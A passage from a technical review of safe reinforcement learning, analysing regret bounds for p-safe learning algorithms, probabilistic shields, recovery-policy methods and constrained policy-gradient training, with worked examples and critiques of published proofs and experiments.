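This has a solution only if h ≤ p/T. For p = 0.5 and T = 5, a safe action with h = 0.05 requires q to be at least 0.947. At h = 0.1, the safe action's risk equals the whole allowance of p/T, so q must be 1 and the baseline no longer explores in the proxy states.

Someone also has to establish h. For p = 0.01 and T = 1,000, h can be at most 0.00001. By the 3/n rule, certifying this by counting takes about 300,000 accident-free trials of each action. The algorithm uses the designer's value without checking it, so if a supposedly safe action is not safe, the agent may violate the limit from the first episode.

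### Runs of bounded length

Both papers assume that some fixed T bounds the length of every run under every policy. They infer this from the weaker property that every run ends with probability one, but that property does not imply a fixed bound, as shown earlier.

The stronger assumption rules out any loop in the living set. Suppose some policy can return to a state x with probability r > 0 before the run ends. It can then return n times with probability rⁿ, which is positive for every n, so the run has no fixed maximum length. Each run must therefore visit each living state at most once, and T need not exceed the number of states.

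The five-state example meets this condition, but few practical problems do. A robot on a grid may step back to the square it came from, or its wheels may slip and leave it where it was. The earlier two-state chain also fails the condition, because the process stays in the same state with probability 0.4.

For the baseline, the designer can replace T with an upper bound on the expected length of a run, because the total risk is the expected sum of one-step risks, which is at most (1 − q) times the expected length. For example, if a run ends with probability one half at each step, its expected length is 2, so q ≥ 1 − p/2 is sufficient even though runs have no maximum length T. The three-width argument also works without a maximum length, as long as the expected numbers of visits are finite.

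The regret bounds rely on T. To get them, a designer can add the current step to the state and stop every run at step T. This multiplies the number of states by T, but the agent can pool its counts across time steps because the transition probabilities do not change.

### pSRL and its regret bound

The 2026 paper calls its first algorithm pSRL, for p-safe reinforcement learning. It follows the same four steps as the 2024 algorithm, but allows runs to continue after an accident and has a much larger exploration bonus. It also comes with a bound on regret, the total reward that the agent misses because it does not follow the optimal policy from the start:

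R(K) = Σ_k [J* − J_k],

where J* is the optimal expected reward and J_k is the expected reward of the policy in episode k. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, according to the paper, the regret of pSRL is at most of the order of

|X| √(|A|T³K) / (p − p_s),

apart from logarithmic factors, where p_s is the baseline's risk. Since √K grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode tends to zero. For comparison, Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give the regret of DOPE as of the order of √(S²AH⁶K)/(b − c⁰). In their notation, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the horizon, b is the cost limit and c⁰ is the baseline's cost. The bound for pSRL grows more slowly with the length of a run, but DOPE allows the transition probabilities to change at every step, which is a harder problem.

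In the five-state example, the 2026 paper divides the rewards by ten and treats them as negative costs. The baseline then loses about 0.165 per episode compared with the optimum. If all hidden constants and logarithms were 1, the regret bound would be 206√K, which would fall below the regret of following the baseline only after about 1.6 million episodes.

The proof also leaves out the episodes in which the agent follows the baseline. It compares the agent's policy with the optimistic model P̃ in every episode, but P̃ exists only when the program has a solution. In the original reward units, the baseline earns 2.32 per episode against an optimum of 3.97, so 15,000 baseline episodes add about 25,000 to the regret. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with K, so the √K term still dominates when K is very large. But that number depends strongly on p − p_s, because the widths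 have to shrink to roughly the size of this margin before the baseline satisfies the inflated constraint.

The safety theorem also needs a correction if the agent can leave the unsafe set. In that case, the agent must use separate policies before and after the first accident, as in the passage example from the section on the best policy.

### What entropy regularisation changes

Linear programs have solutions at the corners of the set of permitted policies. When two corners are almost equally good, a small change in the estimates can move the solution from one to the other, so the agent's behaviour may change abruptly between episodes even though it has learned almost nothing new.

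Mazumdar and colleagues address this with a second algorithm, ER-pSRL. It replaces the exploration bonus with an entropy term, which rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many actions. If ξ(x, a) is the expected number of visits, before and after an accident, the term is

H(ξ) = −(ξ/2T) ln((ξ + η)/2T),

where η is a small positive number. The objective adds αε̂(x, a)H(ξ(x, a)) for each pair. Because this function is curved, the best solution shifts gradually as the estimates change. The factor ε̂ reduces the influence of the entropy term as the agent collects data.

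The constraints are the same as for pSRL, so the three-width argument applies unchanged. Entropy affects which of the permitted policies the agent chooses.

According to the 2026 paper, entropy also improves the regret bound to |X|√(|A|T³K), without the factor 1/(p − p_s). The proof does not support this. The coefficient is

α = 8T² / [(p − p_s) ln(2T/(T + η))],

which contains the same factor. In the last step of the proof, α multiplies the sum of the interval widths, and the factor should carry over to the result but disappears. Keeping it gives a bound of the same order as for pSRL. With T = 5 and η = 0.1, the constant in front of the widths is about 6.8 times *larger* than the corresponding one for pSRL.

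These coefficients also make exploration far more important than reward for a long time. With a million episodes planned, the widths for action 1 in state 3 still add up to 0.028 after 100,000 visits. pSRL multiplies this by 4T/(p − p_s), which gives a bonus of about 1.5 per visit, while the largest reward in the rescaled example is 0.4. In ER-pSRL, an action taken once per run has an entropy bonus of nearly 5. Both bonuses use the paper's value of 0.116 for p_s, and the correct value of 0.087 lowers them by about 7 per cent.

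### Why a small margin makes learning slow

A better proof could not remove the margin from the bound, as a simple case shows. Suppose the agent can choose between a baseline with risk p_s and no reward, and an action with a reward of 1 whose risk is either p or slightly more, p + e. If the risk is p, the agent should always take the action. If it is p + e, the agent must choose the baseline with probability at least

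e/(p + e − p_s).

Until a safe agent has enough data to distinguish the two cases, it has to act as if the second were true. Distinguishing them takes about p(1 − p)/e² trials. With p = 0.1 and a million trials, the remaining uncertainty e is about 0.0003. An agent with a harmless baseline then loses 0.3 per cent of the reward, while one whose baseline has a risk of 0.099 loses 23 per cent. The total loss over K episodes grows like √K/(p − p_s) when K is large, where p_s is the baseline's risk.

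*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves a corresponding result for limits on expected discounted cost. The learner has a simulator that it can query in any state. If it may exceed the limit slightly, it needs about as many samples as it would without any limit. If it must not exceed the limit at all, the number of samples grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin between the limit and the best achievable safety. For p-safety, ζ is p minus the lowest risk of any policy. The paper attributes the difficulty to small errors in the estimated cost, which can rule out the best policy, as in the simple case.

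Liu and colleagues extend these results to an agent that learns from whole episodes. They prove that about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the optimal reward while exceeding the limit by at most ε. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, they prove that about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes are enough, and a lower bound of the same order shows that this number cannot be reduced much.

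One can derive the extra factor H²/ζ² from the reward the learner loses by being cautious. To be sure of meeting the limit, the learner tightens it by Δ. A mixture that gives the safest policy a weight of Δ/ζ and the optimal policy the rest meets the tighter limit and loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward. Keeping this loss near ε requires Δ to be about εζ/H, so the learner has to estimate costs to that accuracy. Replacing ε with εζ/H in SAH³/ε² gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

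In the original five-state example, the margin is 0.5 because one policy has no risk. In the altered version, where the safer action in state 3 has a risk of 0.01, a limit of 0.005 leaves a margin of only 0.0022 from state 1. If p-safe learning follows the same formula, the agent needs about 50,000 times as many episodes in the altered version as in the original for the same loss of reward.

*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that learning from recorded data without violations requires a positive margin. The constraint in pSRL shows why. If the safest policy already has a risk of p, adding any positive width eventually puts every policy over the limit, and the agent has to rely on the baseline.

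Liu and colleagues' method gives weaker guarantees during training than pSRL. Its final policy satisfies the limit, but earlier policies may not, and its measure of total violation lets a very safe episode offset an unsafe one. This suits training in a simulator, but an operator training on a real machine would also care about the earlier policies.

### The experiments

The 2024 and 2026 papers both test their algorithms on the five-state example, with p = 0.5, a confidence parameter of 0.01 and T = 5. In the 2026 results, which are averages over five independent runs, the regret per episode varied widely for pSRL but stayed fairly steady for ER-pSRL, which also had a lower total regret. The accident probability stayed below 0.5 in every episode for both algorithms.

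The entropy term is expected to make behaviour smoother, and the comparison gives limited evidence that it does. It does not show that entropy lowers regret in general, because an MDP with three decisions and no loops may favour one algorithm by chance. Five runs are also too few to test the claim that learning stays safe with probability at least 0.98. Even if every run were safe, the data would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

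Both papers also compare an agent that knows the proxy set with one that treats every living state as a proxy state, and in both the informed agent had lower regret. The two baselines earn almost the same, 2.32 and 2.31 per episode, so following the baseline cannot explain much of a difference. The difference more likely comes from the data the baselines produce. In state 1, the informed agent takes both actions equally often, while the other takes action 1 only 10 per cent of the time and so learns about it more slowly.

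### How many accidents "no violation" allows

As in the earlier work on model-free verification, learning "without violation" means keeping every policy p-safe, so K episodes can still result in up to pK accidents on average, or 500 accidents in 1,000 episodes when p = 0.5.

The agent may have far fewer accidents, since the baseline's risk in the five-state example is only 0.087. But 15,000 episodes with this baseline involve about 1,300 accidents, all before the agent uses its first learned policy. Lowering p reduces the risk per episode but lengthens the wait for a learned policy, because the baseline explores less and the margin for the intervals shrinks.

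If an operator can accept only one accident on average in 15,000 training episodes, p is about 0.00007. With T = 5, the baseline may then take the risky action about once in 75,000 visits, so it would probably never try that action in state 3 during training. Learning about a dangerous action within this limit requires information from elsewhere, such as a simulator, records of earlier accidents or a model of the machine.

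## Restricting actions at run time with probabilistic shields

The algorithms in the previous section keep within the limit by solving a large optimization problem before every episode. A shield instead separates safety from learning by checking each action the agent proposes and replacing those that would break the safety requirement before they reach the environment. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then learn to maximize the reward, and the requirement should hold even if that algorithm proposes unsafe actions.

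Early shields for reinforcement learning allowed an action only if the agent could still avoid the unsafe set with certainty afterwards. In the five-state example, such a shield allows both actions in state 1 but only action 2 in states 2 and 3. In the altered version, where action 2 in state 3 has a 1 per cent risk, it allows no action in state 3.

### The probabilistic shield of 2018

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020; first posted in 2018) replaced the ban with a comparison of the actions' risks. For each action, the method computes the lowest total risk the agent can still achieve after taking it. An action is allowed if δ times this risk is at most the risk of the safest action. The tuning parameter δ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the confidence parameter. Only the safest actions are allowed at δ = 1, and every action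 is allowed at δ = 0.

With δ = 0.1, an action may be up to ten times as risky as the safest one. In state 1 of the altered example, the two actions have lowest achievable risks of 0.0028 and 0.0092, so the shield allows both. In state 3 the risks are 0.8 and 0.01, so the shield blocks action 1. In the original example the safest action has zero risk, so the shield allows only zero-risk actions, as an absolute ban would.

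Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps. The safety calculation can omit the food, which reduces the largest model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². On a 9 × 7 board with one ghost, the agent won 84 per cent of its 300 training games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. With three ghosts on a larger board, the shield raised the win rate only from 1 to 7 per cent, because a ten-step horizon was too short to prevent the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

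### Why filtering single actions is not enough

The shield compares each action only with the safest action available in the current state. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the lowest achievable risk at the start is 0.0001. The agent may move to a state where this risk is 0.001, then to one where it is 0.01, and then to one where it is 0.1. The shield allows every step, even though the final risk is a thousand times the original. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability.

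A fixed cap has the same weakness. A shield with a cap of p = 0.4 blocks an action only if its lowest achievable total risk exceeds 0.4. In the earlier example, with a 0.3 risk in each of two states, this shield allows both risky actions, although together they exceed the limit.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) had already described this problem. In its example, three of four deterministic policies keep the risk within a limit of 0.3, but allowing every action these three use also allows the fourth, whose risk is 0.36. Listing the forbidden combinations is impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Its method instead computes one set of actions that is safe in every combination, lets the agent learn within that set, and then searches for another set that might allow a better policy.

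A shield could also be based on the worst case for all later choices. This would bound the total risk, but Jansen and colleagues point out that it may be too restrictive and leave the agent with no permitted action.

### Carrying a risk budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the problem by recording how much risk the agent may still take. The state becomes a pair (x, q), where q is the remaining allowance, and a run starts with q = p. At each step, the agent proposes probabilities for its actions and an allowance q_y for every possible next state y. The shield enforces two conditions:

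- Weighted by the probabilities of the next states, the allowances average to at most q. An unsafe state counts as 1.
- No q_y is below the lowest risk achievable from y.

This uses the recursion for remaining allowances from the section on the best policy to restrict a learner. The second condition ensures the agent never reaches a state with an allowance it cannot stay within.

To follow the optimal policy in the five-state example with p = 0.5, the agent gives state 2 an allowance of 0.16 and state 3 an allowance of 0.8. As calculated earlier, these average to exactly the limit:

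0.46875 × 0.16 + 0.53125 × 0.8 = 0.5.

In state 2, it takes action 2, which leads to state 3 with probability 0.2. It can again give state 3 an allowance of 0.8, because 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. That allowance is just enough to permit the risky action in state 3.

Suppose instead that the agent reaches state 2 with an allowance of 0.16 and proposes action 1, which has a risk of 0.8. If the agent still requests an allowance of 0.8 for state 3, the shield must replace action 1 entirely. With no allowance for state 3, the agent may take action 1 with probability 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but it must then take the harmless action whenever it reaches state 3.

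The allowance q, counted as 1 in unsafe states, is a barrier certificate on the enlarged state space, so the accident probability from (x, q) is at most q. This bound holds however the agent chooses among the permitted proposals, so every policy it tries during training is p-safe.

The agent also decides how to divide its allowance, which affects its reward. If it had to give 0.5 to both state 2 and state 3, it could earn at most 3.78 from state 1, compared with the optimum of 3.97. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the lowest achievable risks are exact, the best policy under the shield is optimal among all p-safe policies. In practice they use upper bounds from interval iteration, since an underestimate could allow an unsafe policy. As the bounds tighten, the best reward under the shield approaches the optimum if some policy has a risk strictly below p.

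Both results assume known "safety dynamics", the part of the model that determines the risk. The rewards and the rest of the environment may be unknown. The experiments covered these simulated environments:

| Environment | States | Steps per episode | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb, two versions | 81 and 900 | 100 and 250 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 600 | 0.01 |
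| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

In media streaming, for instance, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty, and an episode is unsafe if the agent uses the fast connection more than 20 times. In bridge crossing, the agent must reach the far side without slipping into lava.

The agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies. With the shield, it stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment and reached a reward of 1 or nearly 1 in the colour bomb and bridge tasks. It learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield in most tasks, and much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where the direct route is too dangerous. Two algorithms that limit expected cost, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, failed to optimise the reward in some tasks. The comparison favours the shield because, unlike those two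 algorithms, it is given the safety dynamics.

### ProSh: budgets without a model

Without the transition probabilities, a shield cannot check whether the allowances average to the right number. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned estimate instead. Its algorithm, ProSh, limits the expected discounted cost, so it gives p-safety only if the cost is suitably chosen and there is no discounting.

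ProSh trains a backup critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. The agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action, and the shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate. If the average budget then exceeds the current budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the current budget.

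After an action, ProSh gives each possible next state the same margin above that state's estimated minimum. This rule needs no transition probabilities, but the agent cannot give one outcome of an action a larger margin than another. Under this rule, the best achievable reward in the five-state example is 3.82, with exact estimates and accident probability as the cost. The paper proves that the shield preserves the optimum only in deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome.

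The safety guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is Δ and the cost discount factor is γ, the expected cost is at most the initial budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which is as large as the cost limit in four of the paper's six experiments.

Those experiments used simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium suite, with three training runs per task. In two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh's average cost stayed within the limit of 10 throughout training. In two tasks where the robot circles inside a boundary, its average cost stayed within that limit after a few steps. ProSh was not fully safe in the two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, where the limit was 5. PPO-Saute, a method that adds the remaining safety budget to the state, stayed within the limit in those two tasks but earned almost no reward.

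### Safety against freedom of action

A good shield should also avoid interfering with safe policies. Shields that allow no risk of an accident prevent every accident and never interfere with a zero-risk policy. But Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that when the limit on accident probability is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both enforce the limit and avoid interfering with safe policies in every MDP.

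In a simplified version of their example, the agent enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. In each room, one action leads to the goal and the other to a certain accident. With p = 0.5, the agent may take the dangerous action in one room but not in both. When the agent proposes that action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Blocking the action interferes with the safe policy that takes it only in the first room, while allowing it in both rooms permits a policy with a risk of 1.

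The budget shield avoids this obstacle by requiring more information from the agent. The agent has to announce its allowances for both rooms before it enters either one. Heck and colleagues study shields that work with any existing agent, which only proposes actions, and the two rooms show how these differ:

- An *optimistic* shield assumes the safest behaviour in the room the agent did not enter. It allows the dangerous action in both rooms, so it never blocks a safe policy but does not guarantee p-safety.
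- A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst behaviour there and blocks the dangerous action in both rooms.
- A *saturated* shield divides the risk in advance, for example by allowing the dangerous action only in the first room. It is safe, and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe.

Saturated shields always exist, but the paper gives no general algorithm for computing one. Instead, it approaches a saturated shield step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then adds choices from recorded behaviour one at a time, together with the histories that led to them, and keeps each addition only if the riskiest policy now allowed still meets the limit. The order of additions affects the resulting shield, since adding the dangerous action in the first room rules it out in the second.

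The *offline* version uses an existing log. The *online* version learns from the agent's own episodes. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating during an episode would be unsafe because the shield would then allow the dangerous action in whichever room the agent entered, making the total risk 1.

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four simulated tasks with up to 87,000 states, using a fully known model. Each table entry gives the accident probability and the share of proposed actions the shield allowed, for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. The δ-shield here is an additive version, which lets the lowest achievable risk rise by a fixed amount at each step.

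| Task | Limit | Safest actions only | δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.05 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
| Small drone task | 0.05 | 0; 21% | 0.001; 21% | 0.049; 25% | 0.050; 26% | 0; 21% |
| Small drone task | 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
| Large drone task | 0.2 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% | 0; 16% |

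The δ-shield often behaved either like an absolute ban or like no shield at all. In the large drone task it met the limit and allowed more than any of the safe shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The pessimistic shield was too restrictive to be useful.

The memoryless shield, which ignores how the agent reached its current state, was usually stricter than the offline one. But it was more permissive than the other shields when the agent moved at random in the small drone task. At a limit of 0.2, it allowed 81 per cent of that agent's actions, while the online and offline shields allowed 72 per cent, no more than the ban did. A random agent seldom repeats a whole history, so it gains little from permissions tied to histories.

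The shields used modest computing resources. The slowest checked about 700 actions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. In most tasks, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps.

### RECREG and the recovery policy

*RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise risk. At step t, the agent may take the task policy's action if the total risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit ε_t. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action. The designer chooses step limits that sum to at most p, such as p/T for each of T steps.

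The unsafe event can also depend on the order of earlier events. For the game Seaquest, one requirement is that a submarine surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A small automaton tracks the countdown, and adding its state to the MDP's state reduces the requirement to avoiding a set U.

The total risk can exceed p even if the backup policy's own risk from the start is below p. The paper concludes otherwise because its proof omits accidents that happen under the backup policy before the task policy acts. Suppose p = 0.1 and each of two steps has a limit of 0.05. In the first state, every action has a risk of 0.09, so the backup policy acts. In the second, the backup policy is harmless, but the shield allows a task action with a risk of 0.04. The total risk is then 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 ≈ 0.126. The designer can keep the total risk to at most p by making the step limits sum to p minus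 the backup policy's starting risk.

RECREG has three modes. The exact mode uses known transition probabilities. The model-based mode estimates them and guarantees safety with high probability once the agent has tried every action often enough. The required number of trials is of the order of

(H/ε′)² |X| ln(|A||X|/δ),

where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ is smaller than the step limit and δ is the confidence parameter. With H = 10 and a step limit of 0.0001, the first factor alone exceeds ten billion. The model-free mode learns the backup policy's risk directly and becomes reliable only as that estimate converges.

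### Which guarantees hold during training

| Method | Information needed | Safety during training | What holds only in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 δ-shield | Model | No bound on the whole run | No bound on the whole run |
| Budget shield (2025) | Exact safety dynamics | Risk at most p | Optimal reward |
| ProSh | None in advance | Expected cost within the budget plus the critic's error | Cost limit without the added error; near-optimal reward if deterministic |
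| Offline and online shields (2026) | Exact model | Risk at most p | Saturation |
| RECREG, exact | Exact model | Risk at most p, with the correction above | Best reward under the step limits |
| RECREG, model-based | Enough data on every action | High-probability bound, but only after enough trials | Best reward under the step limits |
| RECREG, model-free | None in advance | None | Safety and best reward under the step limits |

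As with the linear program, a wrong model can put the actual risk above the limit even when the risk the shield calculates is within it. For unknown dynamics, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest a shield based on a cautious estimate that improves with data, but they leave this to future work.

RECREG also has a version for high-dimensional environments that simulates future steps in a learned neural-network model. In Seaquest, this version got more reward than the other methods tested while keeping violations low. Its guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate.

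### The objection that shields are too conservative

A shield that blocks too much can stop the agent from discovering a better policy. In the five-state example with p = 0.5, the ban reduces the best reward from 3.97 to 2.18. RECREG's step limits have the same effect, because no single limit can exceed 0.5 and the risky action needs a limit of 0.8. RECREG tests each action on its own, so it cannot account for the chance that the agent never reaches state 3.

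Jansen and colleagues use "iterative weakening", in which the shield lowers δ when the agent stops making progress and allows more actions until progress resumes. This may help the agent get past an obstacle, but it loosens a shield that already gives no bound for the whole run. Heck and colleagues instead expand the set of allowed choices only as far as the limit permits.

For RECREG, the paper suggests a running budget as a less conservative alternative to equal step limits. After each step, the shield subtracts the immediate risk and adjusts the remainder to account for the agent's survival. With a budget q and an immediate risk κ, every surviving next state presumably gets the same allowance, (q − κ)/(1 − κ), which can be too little for some of them. If two equally likely next states have lowest achievable risks of 0.2 and 0, and each is allowed 0.1, the total risk can reach (0.2 + 0.1)/2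 = 0.15. The budget shield's second condition excludes this case.

The budget shield has the strongest theoretical reply, since it preserves the optimal policy. The agent still has to find that policy, however, and choosing an allowance for every possible next state makes the search harder. *RECREG* compares its exact mode with the budget shield on four tasks:

| Task | Risk limit | RECREG: accidents | RECREG: reward | Budget shield: accidents | Budget shield: reward |
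|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | 4.9% | −21.4 | 1.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.2% | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 1% | 0.3% | 26.3 | 1.5% | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 1% | 0.3% | 0.995 | 0.7% | 0.966 |

RECREG obtained higher rewards in every task, despite its stricter rule. Each method exceeded the limit once, by about the size of the reported error. The paper attributes the budget shield's lower rewards to its large action space, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states. When most of the reward is available at little risk, as on the bridge, a simple, strict shield gives up little reward. The budget shield is more useful in tasks like the five-state example, where the best policy takes less risk in one state so that it can take more in another.

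## Training neural-network policies under a probability limit

Linear programs and most shields need a finite list of states, but a walking robot has infinitely many. A neural network can still represent the policy. It takes the state as input and outputs the action probabilities π_θ(a | x), where θ now stands for the network's weights, of which there are often hundreds of thousands.

All states share the network's weights, so an update after an accident in one state also changes the agent's behaviour in states it has never visited. The network can therefore learn from limited data, but proofs that treat each state separately no longer apply. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it may stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. The errors of any network that predicts risk are also hard to bound.

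### The gradient of a safety probability

Training a policy with gradient steps requires knowing how the probability of a safe trajectory changes with the network's weights θ. Let P_θ(ω) be the probability of trajectory ω under the policy, and let C(ω) equal 1 if ω contains no accident and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe trajectory is the sum of P_θ(ω)C(ω) over all trajectories. Since ∇P_θ = P_θ ∇log P_θ, the gradient of this sum is the expected value of C(ω) ∇log P_θ(ω).

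The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, which leaves

∇P(safe) = E[ C · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(A_t | X_t) ].

The terms in the sum are called scores. The agent can calculate them from its own network, so it can estimate the gradient from runs without knowing the transition probabilities.

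To check the formula, suppose the agent in the five-state example starts in state 3 and takes the risky action 1 with probability θ. It is safe with probability 1 − 0.8θ, so the gradient should be −0.8. The score is 1/θ for action 1 and −1/(1 − θ) for action 2. The agent takes action 1 and stays safe with probability 0.2θ, and takes action 2 and stays safe with probability 1 − θ, so the formula gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

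### Why the estimate is noisy

When accidents are rare, C is 1 in almost every run, and the estimate consists mostly of scores that cancel out on average. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the first has an accident risk of 0.002 while the second has none. If one weight controls the preference between them, the score is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. The true gradient is −0.0005, but single runs give estimates of about ±0.5. The standard error falls to the size of the gradient only after a million runs.

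Subtracting a baseline of 1 from C leaves the expected value unchanged, because action probabilities always sum to 1 and scores therefore average to zero. Only runs with an accident then contribute, and 1,000 runs are enough for the same precision. But those runs contain one accident on average, so the agent still has to have accidents, or simulate them, to learn which actions cause them.

### The 2023 method

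Chen and colleagues derived this gradient for a limit on the probability of any accident within a fixed horizon. Their first estimator, SPG-REINFORCE, uses the formula without a baseline. A run with an accident adds nothing to the estimate of the safety gradient, since C is then 0. This wastes much of the data early in training, when most runs may be unsafe.

The second estimator, SPG-Actor-Critic, replaces C at each step with the predicted probability of staying safe for the rest of the run, as long as no accident has happened yet. The agent can then learn from the steps before an accident. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement reduces the variance of the factors that multiply the scores. The proof leaves out the scores themselves, so they call it an intuition that the variance of the whole gradient also falls.

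In the two-action example, this change alone barely reduces the noise, because the predicted probabilities are 0.998 and 1 and the estimates are still about ±0.5. If the agent also subtracts the average of the two predictions, 0.999, as a baseline, every run gives an estimate of exactly −0.0005. Combining good predictions with a good baseline can remove noise that neither removes alone.

To combine safety with reward, the method maximises

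J(θ) + λ[P(safe) − (1 − p)]

and adjusts the multiplier λ after each run. With p = 0.05 and a step size of 0.002, λ rises by 0.0019 after an accident and falls by 0.0001 after a safe run, but never below zero. The two changes balance when one run in 20 has an accident.

The theorems cover an idealised version that almost fully maximises this expression before each change to λ. The average reward over training is then at most slightly below the best achievable within the limit, and the average probability of a safe run is eventually at least 1 − p. Individual policies can still break the limit. For instance, a sequence that alternates between policies with risks of zero and 2p has an average risk of p. The theorems do not apply to the experiments, because Chen and colleagues update the policy only once per change to λ in them.

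In one of these experiments, an agent crosses a map with five obstacles in 20 steps. Over 250,000 training runs, the average share of safe runs approached the target of 95 per cent. The average λ settled near 20 with the first estimator and near 10 with the second, which also converged faster. λ rises by only 0.0019 per accident, so reaching 20 takes at least 10,500 accidents, which is acceptable only in simulation.

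The second estimator also did best in the lunar lander test described earlier. The safety constraint reduced the reward more in PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task. The share of safe runs rose from 80.6 per cent without the constraint to 94.3 per cent with it, but the return fell from 14.8 to 6.8.

### Filtering the updates

A multiplier reacts only after accidents have become too frequent. The RSGF-RL algorithm, which Mestres and colleagues deployed on a humanoid robot and a drone, checks each policy update before making it, much as a shield checks each action.

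Let c(θ) be the amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit, so that a negative value means it has room to spare. Let v be the change in the weights that an ordinary learning algorithm proposes. RSGF-RL chooses the change u closest to v that satisfies

αc + ∇c · u + (β/2)|u|² ≤ 0,

and then moves the weights by hu, where h is the step size. The middle term predicts how much the update will worsen safety, and the last leaves a margin for error in that prediction. A policy with room to spare may use up part of it, while one over the limit has to become safer.

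For example, if a single weight has c = −0.02, ∇c = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 1, and the learning algorithm proposes v = 1, the largest permitted change is 0.073. At c = 0, the weight cannot increase. If no change satisfies the condition, the algorithm ignores reward and takes a step chosen only to improve safety.

With exact values and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it. With estimates, Mestres and colleagues prove that all policies in K updates satisfy

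c(θ_t) ≤ Π_t c(θ₀) + (1 − Π_t) b

with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where Π_t is the product of the factors 1 − αh over the updates so far. An initial violation therefore shrinks, and the policy may exceed the limit by up to b. More runs per update reduce the part of b that comes from sampling, but not the part that comes from bias, a systematic error in the estimates. The theorem assumes that c has a smoothly changing gradient, that the steps are small and that every update has a permitted change. A second theorem shows that some of the policies come close to satisfying the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, which may be only a local one.

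The experiments used far less data than the theorem requires. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights. Even if no component of the gradient estimate exceeds 1, keeping the sampling error to 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence over the whole training would require about 80 billion runs per update. Each update in the experiments used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots. Even with enough runs, the theorem would guarantee the removal of only 6 per cent of an initial violation, because training used α = 0.00002 and h = 0.5, and Π_t therefore falls only to 0.94 over about 6,000 updates.

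Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet the conditions on runs and step sizes and that they have no tight bounds on the bias. The experiments also limit the smoothed, discounted cost discussed earlier instead of the accident probability.

### Results on the humanoid and the drone

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl in ten-second simulated episodes. Each task had its own safe set. For squatting, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. The drone, a Crazyflie, flew to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The nominal accident limits were 10 per cent for the humanoid and 5 per cent for the drone.

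Over five training runs per task, RSGF-RL had fewer unsafe episodes than ordinary PPO. On the squatting task, it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at a similar reward, and it was safer and earned a higher reward than CPO. PPO with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe states did about as well as RSGF-RL, so the main advantage of RSGF-RL over that method is not having to search for the penalty.

Mestres and colleagues varied conditions such as friction, sensor errors and delays in simulation, then ran the policies on the real machines without further training. They report that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. This shows that the policies can work on real robots, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because the paper doesn't say how many hardware trials were run or how many failures occurred. It shows the violation rates in simulation only as training curves.

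### Learned certificates for reaching the goal

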